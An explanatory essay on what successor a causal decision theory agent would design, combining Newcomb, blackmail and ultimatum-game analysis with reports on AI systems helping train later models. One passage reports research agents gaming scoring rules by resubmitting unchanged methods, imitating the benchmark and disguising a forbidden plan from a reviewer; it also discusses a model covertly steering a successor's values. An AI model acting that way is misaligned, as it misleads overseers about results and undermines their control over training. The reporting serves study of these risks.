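Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these figures depend heavily on how inefficient the original code was and don't represent the speedup of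 a real training run. The correctness checks matter more to a designer than the speedup does, because code that passes them should produce much the same system as before, only sooner. Code affects a successor's dispositions when it determines which data the training uses or what the training rewards, and a programmer working on speed is supposed to leave both alone.

A model that proposes training methods has more influence. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to run agents, called automated alignment researchers, that look for ways to train bad behavior out of small, publicly available models. Five agents work in parallel on one type of failure. Each reads a survey of earlier research, proposes a method, and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results. After an automated monitor approves the code, the agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes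 on one graphics processor and submits it to a separate evaluator. The agents share their results and keep trying for up to 48 hours.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced human researchers, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. They don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and each winning agent method had the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

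Some of the methods came close to editing a model directly. To defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful, agents combined further training with changes to a "refusal direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses. Changing this pattern affects refusal in general, so it seems far too imprecise for writing the exceptions that Son-of-CDT would want, such as refusing a threatener who has read the new code but giving in to one who works from an old copy.

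Anthropic describes a more open-ended project from April 2026, in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, but the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but as with the alignment researchers, people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules.

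Finally, a model can help choose which of several trained versions to keep. It can choose only from the versions that training has produced, and it normally has to use a scoring rule it didn't write. Chen and colleagues found that agents sometimes tried to get around such rules, and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. In others, the agent either built training data that imitated the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only the resubmissions succeeded, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard. These agents were trying to raise their scores and didn't try hard to avoid detection, so the experiment doesn't measure how much an agent could achieve if it tried hard to favor a particular kind of successor.

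### How much of the work AI systems do

Anthropic measures AI's overall share of the work with its R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 can perform large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

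In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by this measure, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Claude's share was below 1% in February, according to Mint, and 1% in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A person still assigns and supervises the tasks Claude leads. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5, at which a system would identify a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

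In September, OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

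It's hard to say how much this work speeds up the development of better models. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, estimates that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. He assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old, and notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

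The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week investigation whose main findings appear in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control, and much of the gain came from using AI as a research assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

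Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

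Anthropic and METR differ somewhat on how far the company had already come. In a financial filing of November 10, Anthropic said it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI capabilities progress. Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the company based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

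### Who chooses the goals

All of these figures measure how much work AI systems do or how fast the work goes. An agent could do nearly all the work on a successor and still have no say in what the successor should be like. According to OpenAI, its staff still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and they decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning. Anthropic similarly reports that people supply the goals but no longer need to supply the methods, and that Claude remains much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying them out.

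This weakness may be temporary. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, judged whether the researcher or the model had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The choice of moments favored the models, which won only about 20% of the time on another 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. Doing well on both sets would show only that a model can choose the next step of an investigation, which is a much smaller matter than choosing a successor's values.

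Developers also have rules about how a model may use its influence. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to influence the training or values of any AI model, including itself, in ways that its principals (Anthropic and the businesses and users Claude works for) have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. When Claude helps develop other models, it should shape them only in ways that fit its instructions and the intentions behind them. It should not steer them toward its own views about what training should aim for, or try to preserve its own traits in them.

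Suppose Claude concluded that a later model would do better with a firm disposition to refuse blackmail. Under these rules, it would be allowed to suggest this to the people in charge, but not to slip examples of refusal into the training data on its own initiative. Claude's tendency to follow the constitution is a product of training, so the document describes what Anthropic intends but doesn't guarantee what Claude will do.

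Chen and colleagues enforced a stricter rule in their main experiments, where the monitor rejected any method whose training data came from the agent itself or from another leading model. They wanted any improvement to come from the method, not from imitating a better model. The rule also prevents a designer from passing on its dispositions in the easiest way, by having the successor copy its answers. About three quarters of the methods instead used text that the small model had generated itself.

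### What an ideal designer has that these systems lack

The theory of Son-of-CDT assumes that the designer can choose any successor. Current AI systems choose only within an assigned task. For example, Sonnet 5 could decide which examples to write for Opus 4.8, but not which behaviors to correct, how to score them, or whether anyone would use the result. Developers also train the successor to act for them and their customers, not for the model that helped train it, so a model with its own goals could not count on a later model to pursue them.

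No present designer gets exactly the successor it aims for, either. It can influence the training and look at test results, but the tests cover only what someone thought to measure. Giving in to threats was not among the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied, so their agents had no score showing whether they were making it better or worse. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that even without sabotage, AI systems doing alignment research could make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors would notice. The developers would then believe that the next model was aligned when it wasn't. Similarly, a designer that tried to install a commitment to refuse blackmail might believe it had succeeded, while a threatener who had tested the successor more thoroughly knew that it would give in.

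The theory also assumes that the designer chooses at a single moment, like the agent in Arbital's example that gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. But work on a new model is spread over months and many agents. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, even a single automated researcher starts each attempt in a fresh session, with only a file of notes from earlier attempts. Generations of models also overlap. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, in August and September, and in September and October. One model might write data for the next while another grades its answers, and a threatener could study an unfinished version while the work goes on. Each time a CDT agent on such a project wrote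 an example or graded an answer, it would have to work out which forecasts that act could still influence.

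## Does the same cutoff apply when the agent builds a separate successor?

The same cutoff applies because, by a CDT agent's reasoning, building a successor can't influence a forecast that someone has already made from the designer's code. Given a free choice, a CDT designer would build a successor that takes one box when the predictor has read the successor's code and both boxes when the predictor has read only the designer's. The differences between building and rewriting are practical. Work on a successor can go on for months while other people are making forecasts, and a finished successor deters only those who can find out what it is like.

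### From rewriting to building

The argument has four premises:

- A CDT agent ranks the designs available to it by their expected effects.
- A forecast that someone made from the designer's earlier code is not an effect of the design.
- CDT holds fixed whatever an act cannot influence.
- CDT evaluates acts inside the agent's own head in the same way as acts outside it.

The designer therefore gives the earlier forecast the same probability whichever design it considers, so it sees no benefit in a design that would have led to a better forecast.

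The premise about acts inside and outside the head extends the result from rewriting to building. An agent that rewrites itself at noon creates an agent with new code and stops running the old code, which we could just as well describe as building a successor and shutting down. CDT's formula uses only acts, outcomes and probabilities, so its recommendation can't depend on whether the new code runs on the agent's own computer or on another one. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the same cutoff for a CDT agent that writes the code for a new agent and leaves its own unchanged.

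*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) offers a way to represent the difference between acting and designing. Its graphs contain one node for an agent's decision and another for the decision rule that produces it. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the rule. A CDT agent choosing between boxes sets only the decision node, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Setting the rule node instead would change both the decision and the prediction. The paper uses this operation to define functional decision theory, but the operation also describes what a designer physically does to a successor.

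The designer's choice of successor doesn't affect every prediction, however. MacDermott and colleagues consider a CDT agent that plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy, and they draw the shared code as a common cause of both agents' policies. A predictor who has read the designer's code is in the same position as the copy. The code influences both her forecast and the design, but setting the successor's rule changes only what is causally downstream of that rule, so it doesn't change her forecast.

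A thought experiment shows what it means to hold the forecast fixed. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could in principle estimate the quantities CDT needs by randomly assigning acts to many similar agents, provided the predictor could not foresee the assignments. Suppose we did this with designers whose code a predictor had already read, randomly assigning half a one-boxing design and half a two-boxing design. Full boxes would be equally common in both groups, so the two-boxing successors would earn $1,000 more on average. A CDT designer ranks designs as if it were in this experiment, even though its own design is not randomly assigned and the predictor may have foreseen its choice.

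### Newcomb's problem with a successor

Suppose the successor, not the designer, will face Newcomb's problem. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is already full, given that the predictor relied on the designer's earlier code. If she reads the successor instead, assume she reads it perfectly. The designer then values the two simplest designs as follows.

| Design | Predictor read the designer beforehand | Predictor reads the successor |
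|---|---|---|
| Successor takes one box | p × $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Successor takes both boxes | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor read the designer beforehand, a two-boxing successor gains $1,000 whatever the box holds. If she reads the successor, a one-boxing successor gets $999,000 more than a two-boxing one. The designer would therefore like a successor that responds differently in the two cases. (A successor that couldn't tell them apart would need a single disposition for both.)

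As with an agent that rewrites itself, a perfect predictor who has read the designer foresees the exception and leaves the box empty, so the successor gets only $1,000.

The predictor doesn't need to read the successor perfectly for one-boxing to be the better design. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, considers a policy-maker who can influence which decision theory people follow, for instance through education, and who wants to maximize their average payoff. In his model of Newcomb's problem, that payoff is:

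x × P(person takes both boxes) + z × P(predictor expects one box)

Here x is the small sum, z is the large one, and Δ is how much promoting CDT instead of EDT raises the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing. Promoting CDT is better only if Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual sums.

A designer is in much the same position as this policy-maker, since it sets how another agent decides. It should build a one-boxing successor if that raises the chance of a favorable forecast by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Such an increase is likely if the predictor examines the successor even briefly, but doesn't occur if the predictor relies only on the designer's old code.

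An agent that rewrites itself cannot change its own first version, but an agent that builds a separate successor chooses the successor's first version. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) mentions a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor uses the agent's genes. Once the agent has been born, a commitment to one-boxing comes too late to influence the predictor, so CDT still recommends taking both boxes. But someone who could choose the genes before the birth would choose ones that lead to one-boxing. A designer can likewise prepare its successor for a predictor who will read the successor's first version, which the successor could never do for itself.

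### Would the designer build a full LDT agent?

Participants in one online discussion disagreed about what a CDT agent would build if it wanted only paperclips and expected to face Newcomblike problems. They considered whether the agent would keep control itself, hand over to a successor with the cutoff, or hand over to one that always followed LDT.

One participant expected the CDT agent to choose the full LDT successor, because that successor would gain more resources when dealing with earlier predictions and so make more paperclips. The agent could get those extra paperclips only by building that successor, so he thought CDT would recommend building it.

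To see where this goes wrong, suppose that each dollar buys one paperclip and that whichever agent is in control will face Newcomb's problem twice. The first predictor has already read the designer and filled her boxes. The second will read that agent and then fill hers. As before, p is the probability that the first predictor's opaque box is full.

| Option | Paperclips the designer expects | Paperclips made if both predictors are perfect |
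|---|---|---|
| Keep control | p × 1,000,000 + 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Build a successor with the cutoff | p × 1,000,000 + 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Build a full LDT successor | p × 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

The participant was comparing how many paperclips each agent would actually make, and by that standard the full LDT successor is by far the best. But the designer compares its own expectations, in which p is the same for every option, so it ranks the successor with the cutoff first, by 1,000 paperclips.

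The first participant accepted that a CDT agent would never bind itself to act like an LDT agent toward existing correlations, but he doubted that this determined what successor it would create. Another participant replied that an agent with full control over its own code is in effect a series of agents, each choosing the next, so if CDT would build a full LDT successor, it would also rewrite itself into one. He added that a CDT agent picks the act that causes the most paperclips only if "causes" has a very specific meaning, under which past predictions are uncorrelated with what the agent does next.

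The first participant then conceded that he had assumed creating a successor would force the predictor to update her prediction about the new agent and put the million in the box. That would make her prediction an effect of the design. He accepted that this was a feature of one particular problem and that we could learn little about CDT from it.

Even on his assumption, the designer would have no reason to prefer the full LDT successor. If the earlier predictor revised her forecast after the handover, a successor with the cutoff would treat the revised forecast as influenced by its design. It would take one box from both predictors and make 2,000,000 paperclips, the same as the LDT successor. The two designs make different numbers of paperclips only when the design can't influence some forecast, and in those cases a CDT designer prefers the cutoff.

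### Could the designer be part of the prediction?

The weakest premise is that the design does not causally affect a forecast made from the designer's code. As in retro blackmail, this premise could be false if the designer is itself a copy that the predictor is running.

Cooper and colleagues investigate how far this idea can bring CDT into line with the policy an agent would have wanted to adopt in advance. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, suppose that an agent thinks it equally likely that it is real or a simulation run by the predictor. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes her to put in $1,000,000. If it is real, taking one box costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by:

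0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

The same calculation applies to a designer deciding whether to give its successor an exception for earlier predictions. If the designer is the simulation, leaving the exception out causes the predictor to fill the real successor's box. If it is the real designer, leaving the exception out costs the successor $1,000. The designer should leave it out if it thinks the chance of being the simulation is more than 1 in 1,001. The cutoff in retro blackmail is 1 in 3.

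It isn't clear how an agent should estimate this chance. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who is right 75% of the time because she first tosses a coin. On heads, she decides at random whether to fill the box. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. Some philosophers would give heads and tails equal probability, then split the probability of tails equally between the real agent and the simulation, which makes the chance of being the simulation one in four. Others would give equal weight to the three possible situations (real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails), which makes it one in three. In Newcomb's problem, either figure would easily be high enough for a designer to leave out the exception. In retro blackmail, one in four would be too low, and at one in three the designer would only break even by leaving it out.

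So the objection could remove the cutoff for some predictors, and a designer that accepted it would build something closer to a full LDT agent. But it needs several assumptions that CDT doesn't supply:

- The designer must believe that it could be the predictor's model. Cooper and colleagues suggest that even without a simulation, an agent might identify with anything that is certain to act as it does. That is a claim about how agents should locate themselves in the world, and a causal decision theorist can reject it.
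- A simulated designer must care how much money the real successor makes.
- The forecast must change smoothly as the agent changes its probability of acting in a certain way. Cooper and colleagues prove that where the forecast can jump, there are problems in which no reasonable set of beliefs about being a copy makes CDT choose the best policy.

Threats may not meet the smoothness requirement. Suppose a threatener calculates from the designer's code how likely the successor is to pay, and acts only if that probability is above 60%. A tiny change in the code could then make the threatener switch from never acting to always acting. The proof doesn't show that CDT must fail in this case, but the positive results of Cooper and colleagues don't cover it.

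Those results also show only that a CDT agent could consistently follow the best policy, meaning that an agent expecting to follow it would see no reason to deviate. Other policies can also meet this condition. In one of their examples, a woman faces a Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin who reasons much as she does and who has to make her own choice twice. Three policies are stable for the woman: always defecting, cooperating about 36% of the time, and cooperating about 88% of the time. The 88% policy is the best available and the 36% policy is the worst. So a CDT designer could hold the beliefs that Cooper and colleagues recommend and still settle on a bad design.

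The case for the cutoff therefore requires the designer to be confident that it is not being simulated as part of the forecast. Such confidence seems reasonable for most predictors today, who would have to simulate months of work to reproduce a design project in detail. But with stakes as uneven as those in Newcomb's problem, the designer would have to be more than 99.9% confident.

### A design process that lasts for months

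In a long project, a forecast may depend on some design decisions and not on others.

Suppose a designer works on a successor from January to June, and a predictor copies the unfinished version at the end of March. The predictor uses this copy, together with what she knows about the designer, to decide whether to fill the box that the finished successor will face. Only training done before the copy is made can influence what she finds in it.

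Until the end of March, a CDT designer has reason to train its successor to take only one box from this predictor. From April it has reason to retrain the successor to take both, because by then the predictor's information is fixed and two-boxing is worth an extra $1,000. If the predictor understands the designer well, she will expect the retraining and leave the box empty.

The designer can foresee this too, so in March it would want to prevent its April self from changing the disposition, perhaps by freezing that part of the training or putting another agent in charge of it. If the predictor could see that the arrangement was secure, the successor would get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, so the designer would pay up to $999,000 for the arrangement. In April, it would pay up to $1,000 to escape it. An agent that rewrites itself completely in one step avoids this conflict, but a designer that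 works in stages can face it again each time someone takes a copy.

Most contributions to a project will affect both the successor and the forecast by small amounts. Sjölander's formula for the average payoff also works for these. Suppose that a batch of training examples raises the chance that the successor takes one box by γ and the chance that the predictor expects this by δ. The value of the batch is:

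δ × $1,000,000 − γ × $1,000

Suppose the examples make one-boxing 2 percentage points more likely. If the designer adds them in March and they raise the chance of a favorable forecast by 1 percentage point, its expected gain is $10,000 − $20 = $9,980. If it adds them in April, after the predictor has made her copy, its expected loss is $20.

Suppose that the predictor also gives the finished successor a brief test, which makes her forecast reflect 1% of any late change. The April examples would then raise the chance of a favorable forecast by 0.02 points, which is worth $200, ten times what they cost. So even a brief test is enough to make a CDT designer keep training the successor to take one box. But for blackmail with the stakes of the stock-market case, the threatener's forecast would have to reflect at least a third of any late change before it was worth training the successor to refuse.

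A separate problem arises when thousands of agents work on a successor, because each CDT agent evaluates its own contribution while holding the others fixed. Arbital describes the same reasoning in an election that one candidate is losing by 50,220 votes to 50,833. A CDT voter calculates that one more vote would raise the candidate's total to 50,221 and change nothing else, ignoring the possibility that many other people are deciding whether to vote in much the same way.

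Suppose that 1,000 agents could each spend $1,000 on examples of refusing blackmail, and that together these examples would make a threatener give up a $100 million demand. A CDT agent would contribute if it thought the chance that its own examples would be decisive was above 1 in 100,000. It might well think so if it had no idea how many examples were needed. But if it expected the others to fall far short, it would contribute nothing. If all 1,000 agents were copies of one model with that same expectation, none would contribute and the threatener would make the demand. A single agent in charge of the whole training set would pay the full $1 million to prevent it.

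### Who can observe the design

A change to the successor influences a predictor only if she can learn about it. Economists have studied this condition in work on strategic delegation, in which someone hands a decision to an agent with different incentives in order to change how others behave. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) models competing firms whose owners can reward their managers for sales as well as profit.

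Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is $60 minus the total number of units they produce. If both managers maximize profit, each firm produces 20 units and earns $400. But if one owner publicly gives her manager a bonus for sales, so that he will produce 30 units, the rival's best response is to cut its output to 15. The profit per unit falls to $15, but the owner now earns $450 and the rival only $225.

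| | Rival rewards profit only | Rival rewards sales too |
|---|---|---|
| Owner rewards profit only | $400 | $225 |
| Owner rewards sales too | $450 | $288 |

The table gives the owner's profit, assuming that anyone who offers a bonus chooses the most profitable one. The manager with the bonus is like a successor that refuses blackmail. Once the rival has cut its output to 15, the owner would earn more if the manager produced 22 or 23 units instead of 30, but her advantage comes from employing someone who won't make that adjustment.

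Each owner does better by offering the bonus whatever the other does, but when both offer it they earn $288 each instead of $400. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) contains a similar result for n firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. Without delegation, each firm earns (a − c)²/(n + 1)², which is more than it earns when every firm delegates. Here a − c corresponds to the $60 in the example. Designers of successors might face the same problem, because a threatener can also build an agent, and might build one that carries out its threats even when it expects the target to refuse.

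The advantage disappears if the rival can't see the contract. Suppose the rival expects an ordinary manager and produces 20 units. If the owner has secretly offered the bonus and her manager produces 30, the profit per unit falls to $10 and she earns $300. She would have earned $400 without the bonus, so she has no reason to offer it. Michael Katz's *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) examines when hidden contracts can still act as commitments. They can't in this example, because the rival's output doesn't depend on the contract and the owner therefore treats that output as fixed. A CDT designer ignores an earlier forecast for the same reason.

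Kyle Bagwell showed in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that even a small error in what the rival observes can eliminate the benefit of committing first. His reasoning also applies to the stock-market case. Suppose making a successor refuse blackmail costs $1 million, and the threatener has a test that is 95% accurate at telling refusers from payers. He gains $100 million if he threatens a payer and loses $150 million if he threatens a refuser, so he acts only when he is more than 60% sure that the successor will pay.

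If the threatener is certain that the designer has built a refuser, he will dismiss any contrary test result as an error and won't make a threat. But then the designer could save $1 million by building a payer, so he would be wrong. If he is certain that the designer has built a payer, he will make the threat whatever the test result. A refuser would then cost the designer $151 million and a payer $100 million, so the designer builds a payer, and he is right. Only the second belief, which is bad for the designer, is self-fulfilling.

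This result depends on both sides being completely predictable. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the advantage of committing largely returns if both sides can randomize. With the figures above, in one stable outcome the designer builds a refuser about 93% of the time. The threatener threatens only when the test indicates a payer, and then only about 1% of the time. The designer loses about $1.1 million on average, hardly more than the cost of making the successor refuse.

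The answer depends mostly on whether the threatener relies on the test or on his existing beliefs about the designer. If he acts on the test, a refuser costs the designer $8.5 million on average, including the $1 million to build it, and a payer costs $95 million. If he ignores the test because he is sure he knows what a CDT agent would build, no design can influence him, just as if he had made his forecast before the work began. A designer facing such a threatener would pay up to $91.5 million to make him look at the successor and believe what he saw.

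## Does the successor inherit the designer's exposure or shed it?

A successor inherits the designer's exposure to any threatener who can predict the successor from the designer and will act on that prediction regardless of what the successor is actually like. Having a CDT agent as an ancestor isn't enough by itself to expose the successor.

In a 2018 Facebook debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *Functional Decision Theory*, Michael Cohen doubted that AI safety required a better theory than CDT. He thought it more than 99% likely that things would go well for humanity if people built a superintelligent CDT agent with the right goals. He knew the agent would soon replace itself with something else, but he trusted it to choose a good replacement. Yudkowsky answered that an LDT agent could exploit the replacement as easily as the original.

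### The $9.99 demand

Yudkowsky's example is the ultimatum game. An experimenter puts up $10 for two players, who play only once. The Proposer suggests how to split the money, and the Responder accepts or refuses. If the Responder refuses, neither player gets anything.

A CDT Responder accepts even one cent, because refusing would leave it with nothing. In Yudkowsky's example, however, the CDT agent is the Proposer, and the Responder is an LDT agent that predictably refuses any offer below $9.99. The CDT agent would get nothing if it offered $5, so it offers $9.99 and keeps a cent.

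The reference entry *Ultimatum game* explains how an LDT Responder could arrive at such a policy when offers are in whole dollars. The Responder looks for a proof that some policy would earn it $10, then for a proof that some policy would earn it $9. It finds that refusing everything below $9 would work, because a CDT Proposer that simulated the Responder would foresee the refusals and offer $9.

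A refusal hurts both sides, like the virus in the stock-market case, and the LDT agent adopts this policy only because it expects the CDT agent to give in. The CDT agent ends up with $4.99 less than it would get from an even split.

Yudkowsky claimed that a CDT agent passes this weakness on to whatever it builds. The designer foresees that the LDT agent will reject any successor's offer of less than $9.99. The designer assumes that no design can change this, so it sees no point in building a successor that holds out for half. But the LDT agent refuses only because it has already simulated the designer's reasoning and found that the designer would build a successor that gives in.

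The following table shows what the successor would earn with three possible designs.

| Successor's design | LDT agent will settle for $5 if it can't get more | LDT agent refuses less than $9.99 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Never offers more than $5 | $5 | $0 |
| Always offers $9.99 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Offers $5 to an agent that will settle and $9.99 to one that won't | $5 | $0.01 |

The last design does at least as well as the others in both columns, so a CDT designer with a free choice builds it. But against this design, an LDT agent gets $5 if it is willing to settle and $9.99 if it isn't, so one that foresees the design will refuse.

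An LDT Proposer would not give in so easily. According to *Ultimatum game*, Yudkowsky has informally suggested that if an agent refuses anything less than $9, a Proposer that considers $5 fair should offer $9 at most 55% of the time. The agent would then average at most $4.95, less than the $5 it would get by accepting an even split. Nobody has derived this solution from a formal decision theory, so a fair bargain between two LDT agents is less certain than a bad bargain for a CDT agent.

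### Could the agent replace itself before an adversary exists?

Cohen suggested that an agent that can modify itself freely and is the first of its kind could work all this out and replace itself with something unexploitable before any dangerous adversary came along. Yudkowsky disagreed, because the agent would predict that a later LDT agent would ignore the attempt and go on refusing anything below $9.99.

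Acting early doesn't help in Yudkowsky's scenario, because an LDT agent that appears ten years later can still simulate the original CDT agent. But his answer assumes a lot of foresight on both sides. The LDT agent has to be able to reconstruct the designer's reasoning, and the designer has to be confident that an agent nobody has built yet will refuse whatever it finds.

Suppose the designer is less confident, and the successor won't be able to tell whether an LDT agent is willing to settle. Let r be the chance that it is. A successor that never offers more than $5 earns r × $5 on average, and one that always gives in earns $0.01, so holding out is the better design if r is above 1 in 500. If r is 1 in 10, the LDT agent would have to leave the successor at least 50 cents to make giving in worthwhile. The corresponding threshold in retro blackmail was one in three, because refusing a real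 threat there cost $50 million more than paying, while refusing in the $9.99 game costs only one cent more than giving in.

Cohen's objection is persuasive when the designer acts before it knows much about later agents. The designer's ignorance protects it, because it still thinks holding out might work. Studying future adversaries closely could remove this protection. If the designer became certain that an LDT agent would never settle, it would see nothing to gain from holding out. And if an adversary expected the designer to simulate it, it would have a reason to commit to accepting only a deal lopsided in its own favor.

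### Which agents are the "sons"?

Cohen also doubted that a future LDT agent could identify the sons of a CDT agent. If every agent created after a CDT agent existed counted as a son, everyone would be one, because at least one past human has presumably reasoned causally. He asked whether a later LDT agent would offer an LDT system only one cent if one of the people who built the system had an ancestor who followed CDT. He added that a CDT agent could create agents with its goals in many ways. He was suspicious of any theory that relied on a continuous self, especially for AI systems, which can branch into several instances at once.

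Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, and that CDT agents should tend to arrive at it when they choose what to build. It is as well defined as CDT itself, and an LDT agent can exploit anything that runs it.

An LDT program written by a causal reasoner is not Son-of-CDT and doesn't have its weakness. But the history of a Son-of-CDT successor still matters, because the algorithm makes an exception for forecasts that its design could not have influenced. Suppose a predictor copied all the designer's files in March. A successor that the designer finished in January could have influenced those files, but one that the designer began in June could not. The two successors may therefore respond differently to a threat based on the files, even if they run the same algorithm. To predict either of them, a threatener has to know when the designer built it.

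### Is Son-of-CDT a single thing?

Cohen wasn't persuaded that CDT agents would converge on one algorithm. He thought Son-of-CDT could be anything, depending on which adversaries the designer expected. For example, if the designer expected a rich patron to reward only agents that choose options alphabetically, it would have reason to build one.

Yudkowsky and Cohen can both be right. The same rule, "build whatever would have the best expected effects," leads designers with different beliefs to build different successors. A threatener who knows only that the designer follows CDT may therefore be unable to predict the successor. He also needs to know which adversaries the designer expects, how likely it thinks each one is, and what it can build.

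Cohen then argued that, before the LDT agent appears, the CDT agent will consider every successor it could create. If the LDT agent would treat any of them fairly, the CDT agent will build that one. If the LDT agent would treat none of them fairly, then it must mistreat every agent created since the first CDT reasoner, and it is too late for anyone to avoid that.

The dilemma leaves out the possibility that an LDT agent treats identical agents differently depending on why they exist. *Ultimatum game* recommends this kind of distinction. If a robot refuses everything below $9 and you believe someone designed it that way, you should limit how often you give it $9, since otherwise other agents would turn themselves into such robots. But you shouldn't refuse to harvest a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since it will yield the same amount however you respond.

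People seem to make a similar distinction. *Ultimatum game* reports that human Responders nearly always accept $5 and become more likely to refuse as the offer falls. But they are far more likely to accept $2 if they know the experimenter has forbidden the Proposer to offer more. The Proposer did not choose to offer so little, so refusing would not discourage low offers from Proposers who can offer more.

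An LDT agent could apply the same test to a successor that holds out for half. If a CDT designer had made the successor firm to get better terms, the LDT agent might refuse to reward it. If a programmer had built an identical agent simply because she thought an even split was fair, the LDT agent might accept its $5. The CDT designer might then be unable to build any successor that the LDT agent would treat fairly, although other designers could. This escapes the dilemma only if the LDT agent can find out who designed the successor and why.

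It isn't obvious that an LDT agent would turn down an even split from a firm successor. Under the solution Yudkowsky suggested for two LDT agents, a Responder that considers $5 fair always accepts $5. Refusing would mean giving up $5 to influence what CDT designers build, which makes sense only if those designers can foresee the refusal and will respond by building successors that give in.

### What if the first AI has no rivals?

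Cohen's final objection was that an unbounded first AI would gain a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from ever building a rival able to challenge it. Even a more limited AI would have to do this to meet his standard for success. With no challengers, a better decision theory would bring no further gains. Cohen admitted that he would be conceding a good deal if his case rested on this. The objection accepts that an adversary could exploit the successor, but claims that no such adversary would exist.

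Yudkowsky thought the first AI should instead perform a limited task that would stop the next one, built perhaps three months later, from destroying the world. He said a CDT agent might be good enough for that if it thought only about things fairly near in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every domain, and was not free to modify itself out of these limits. But he considered CDT unsuitable for a project as ambitious as coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer.

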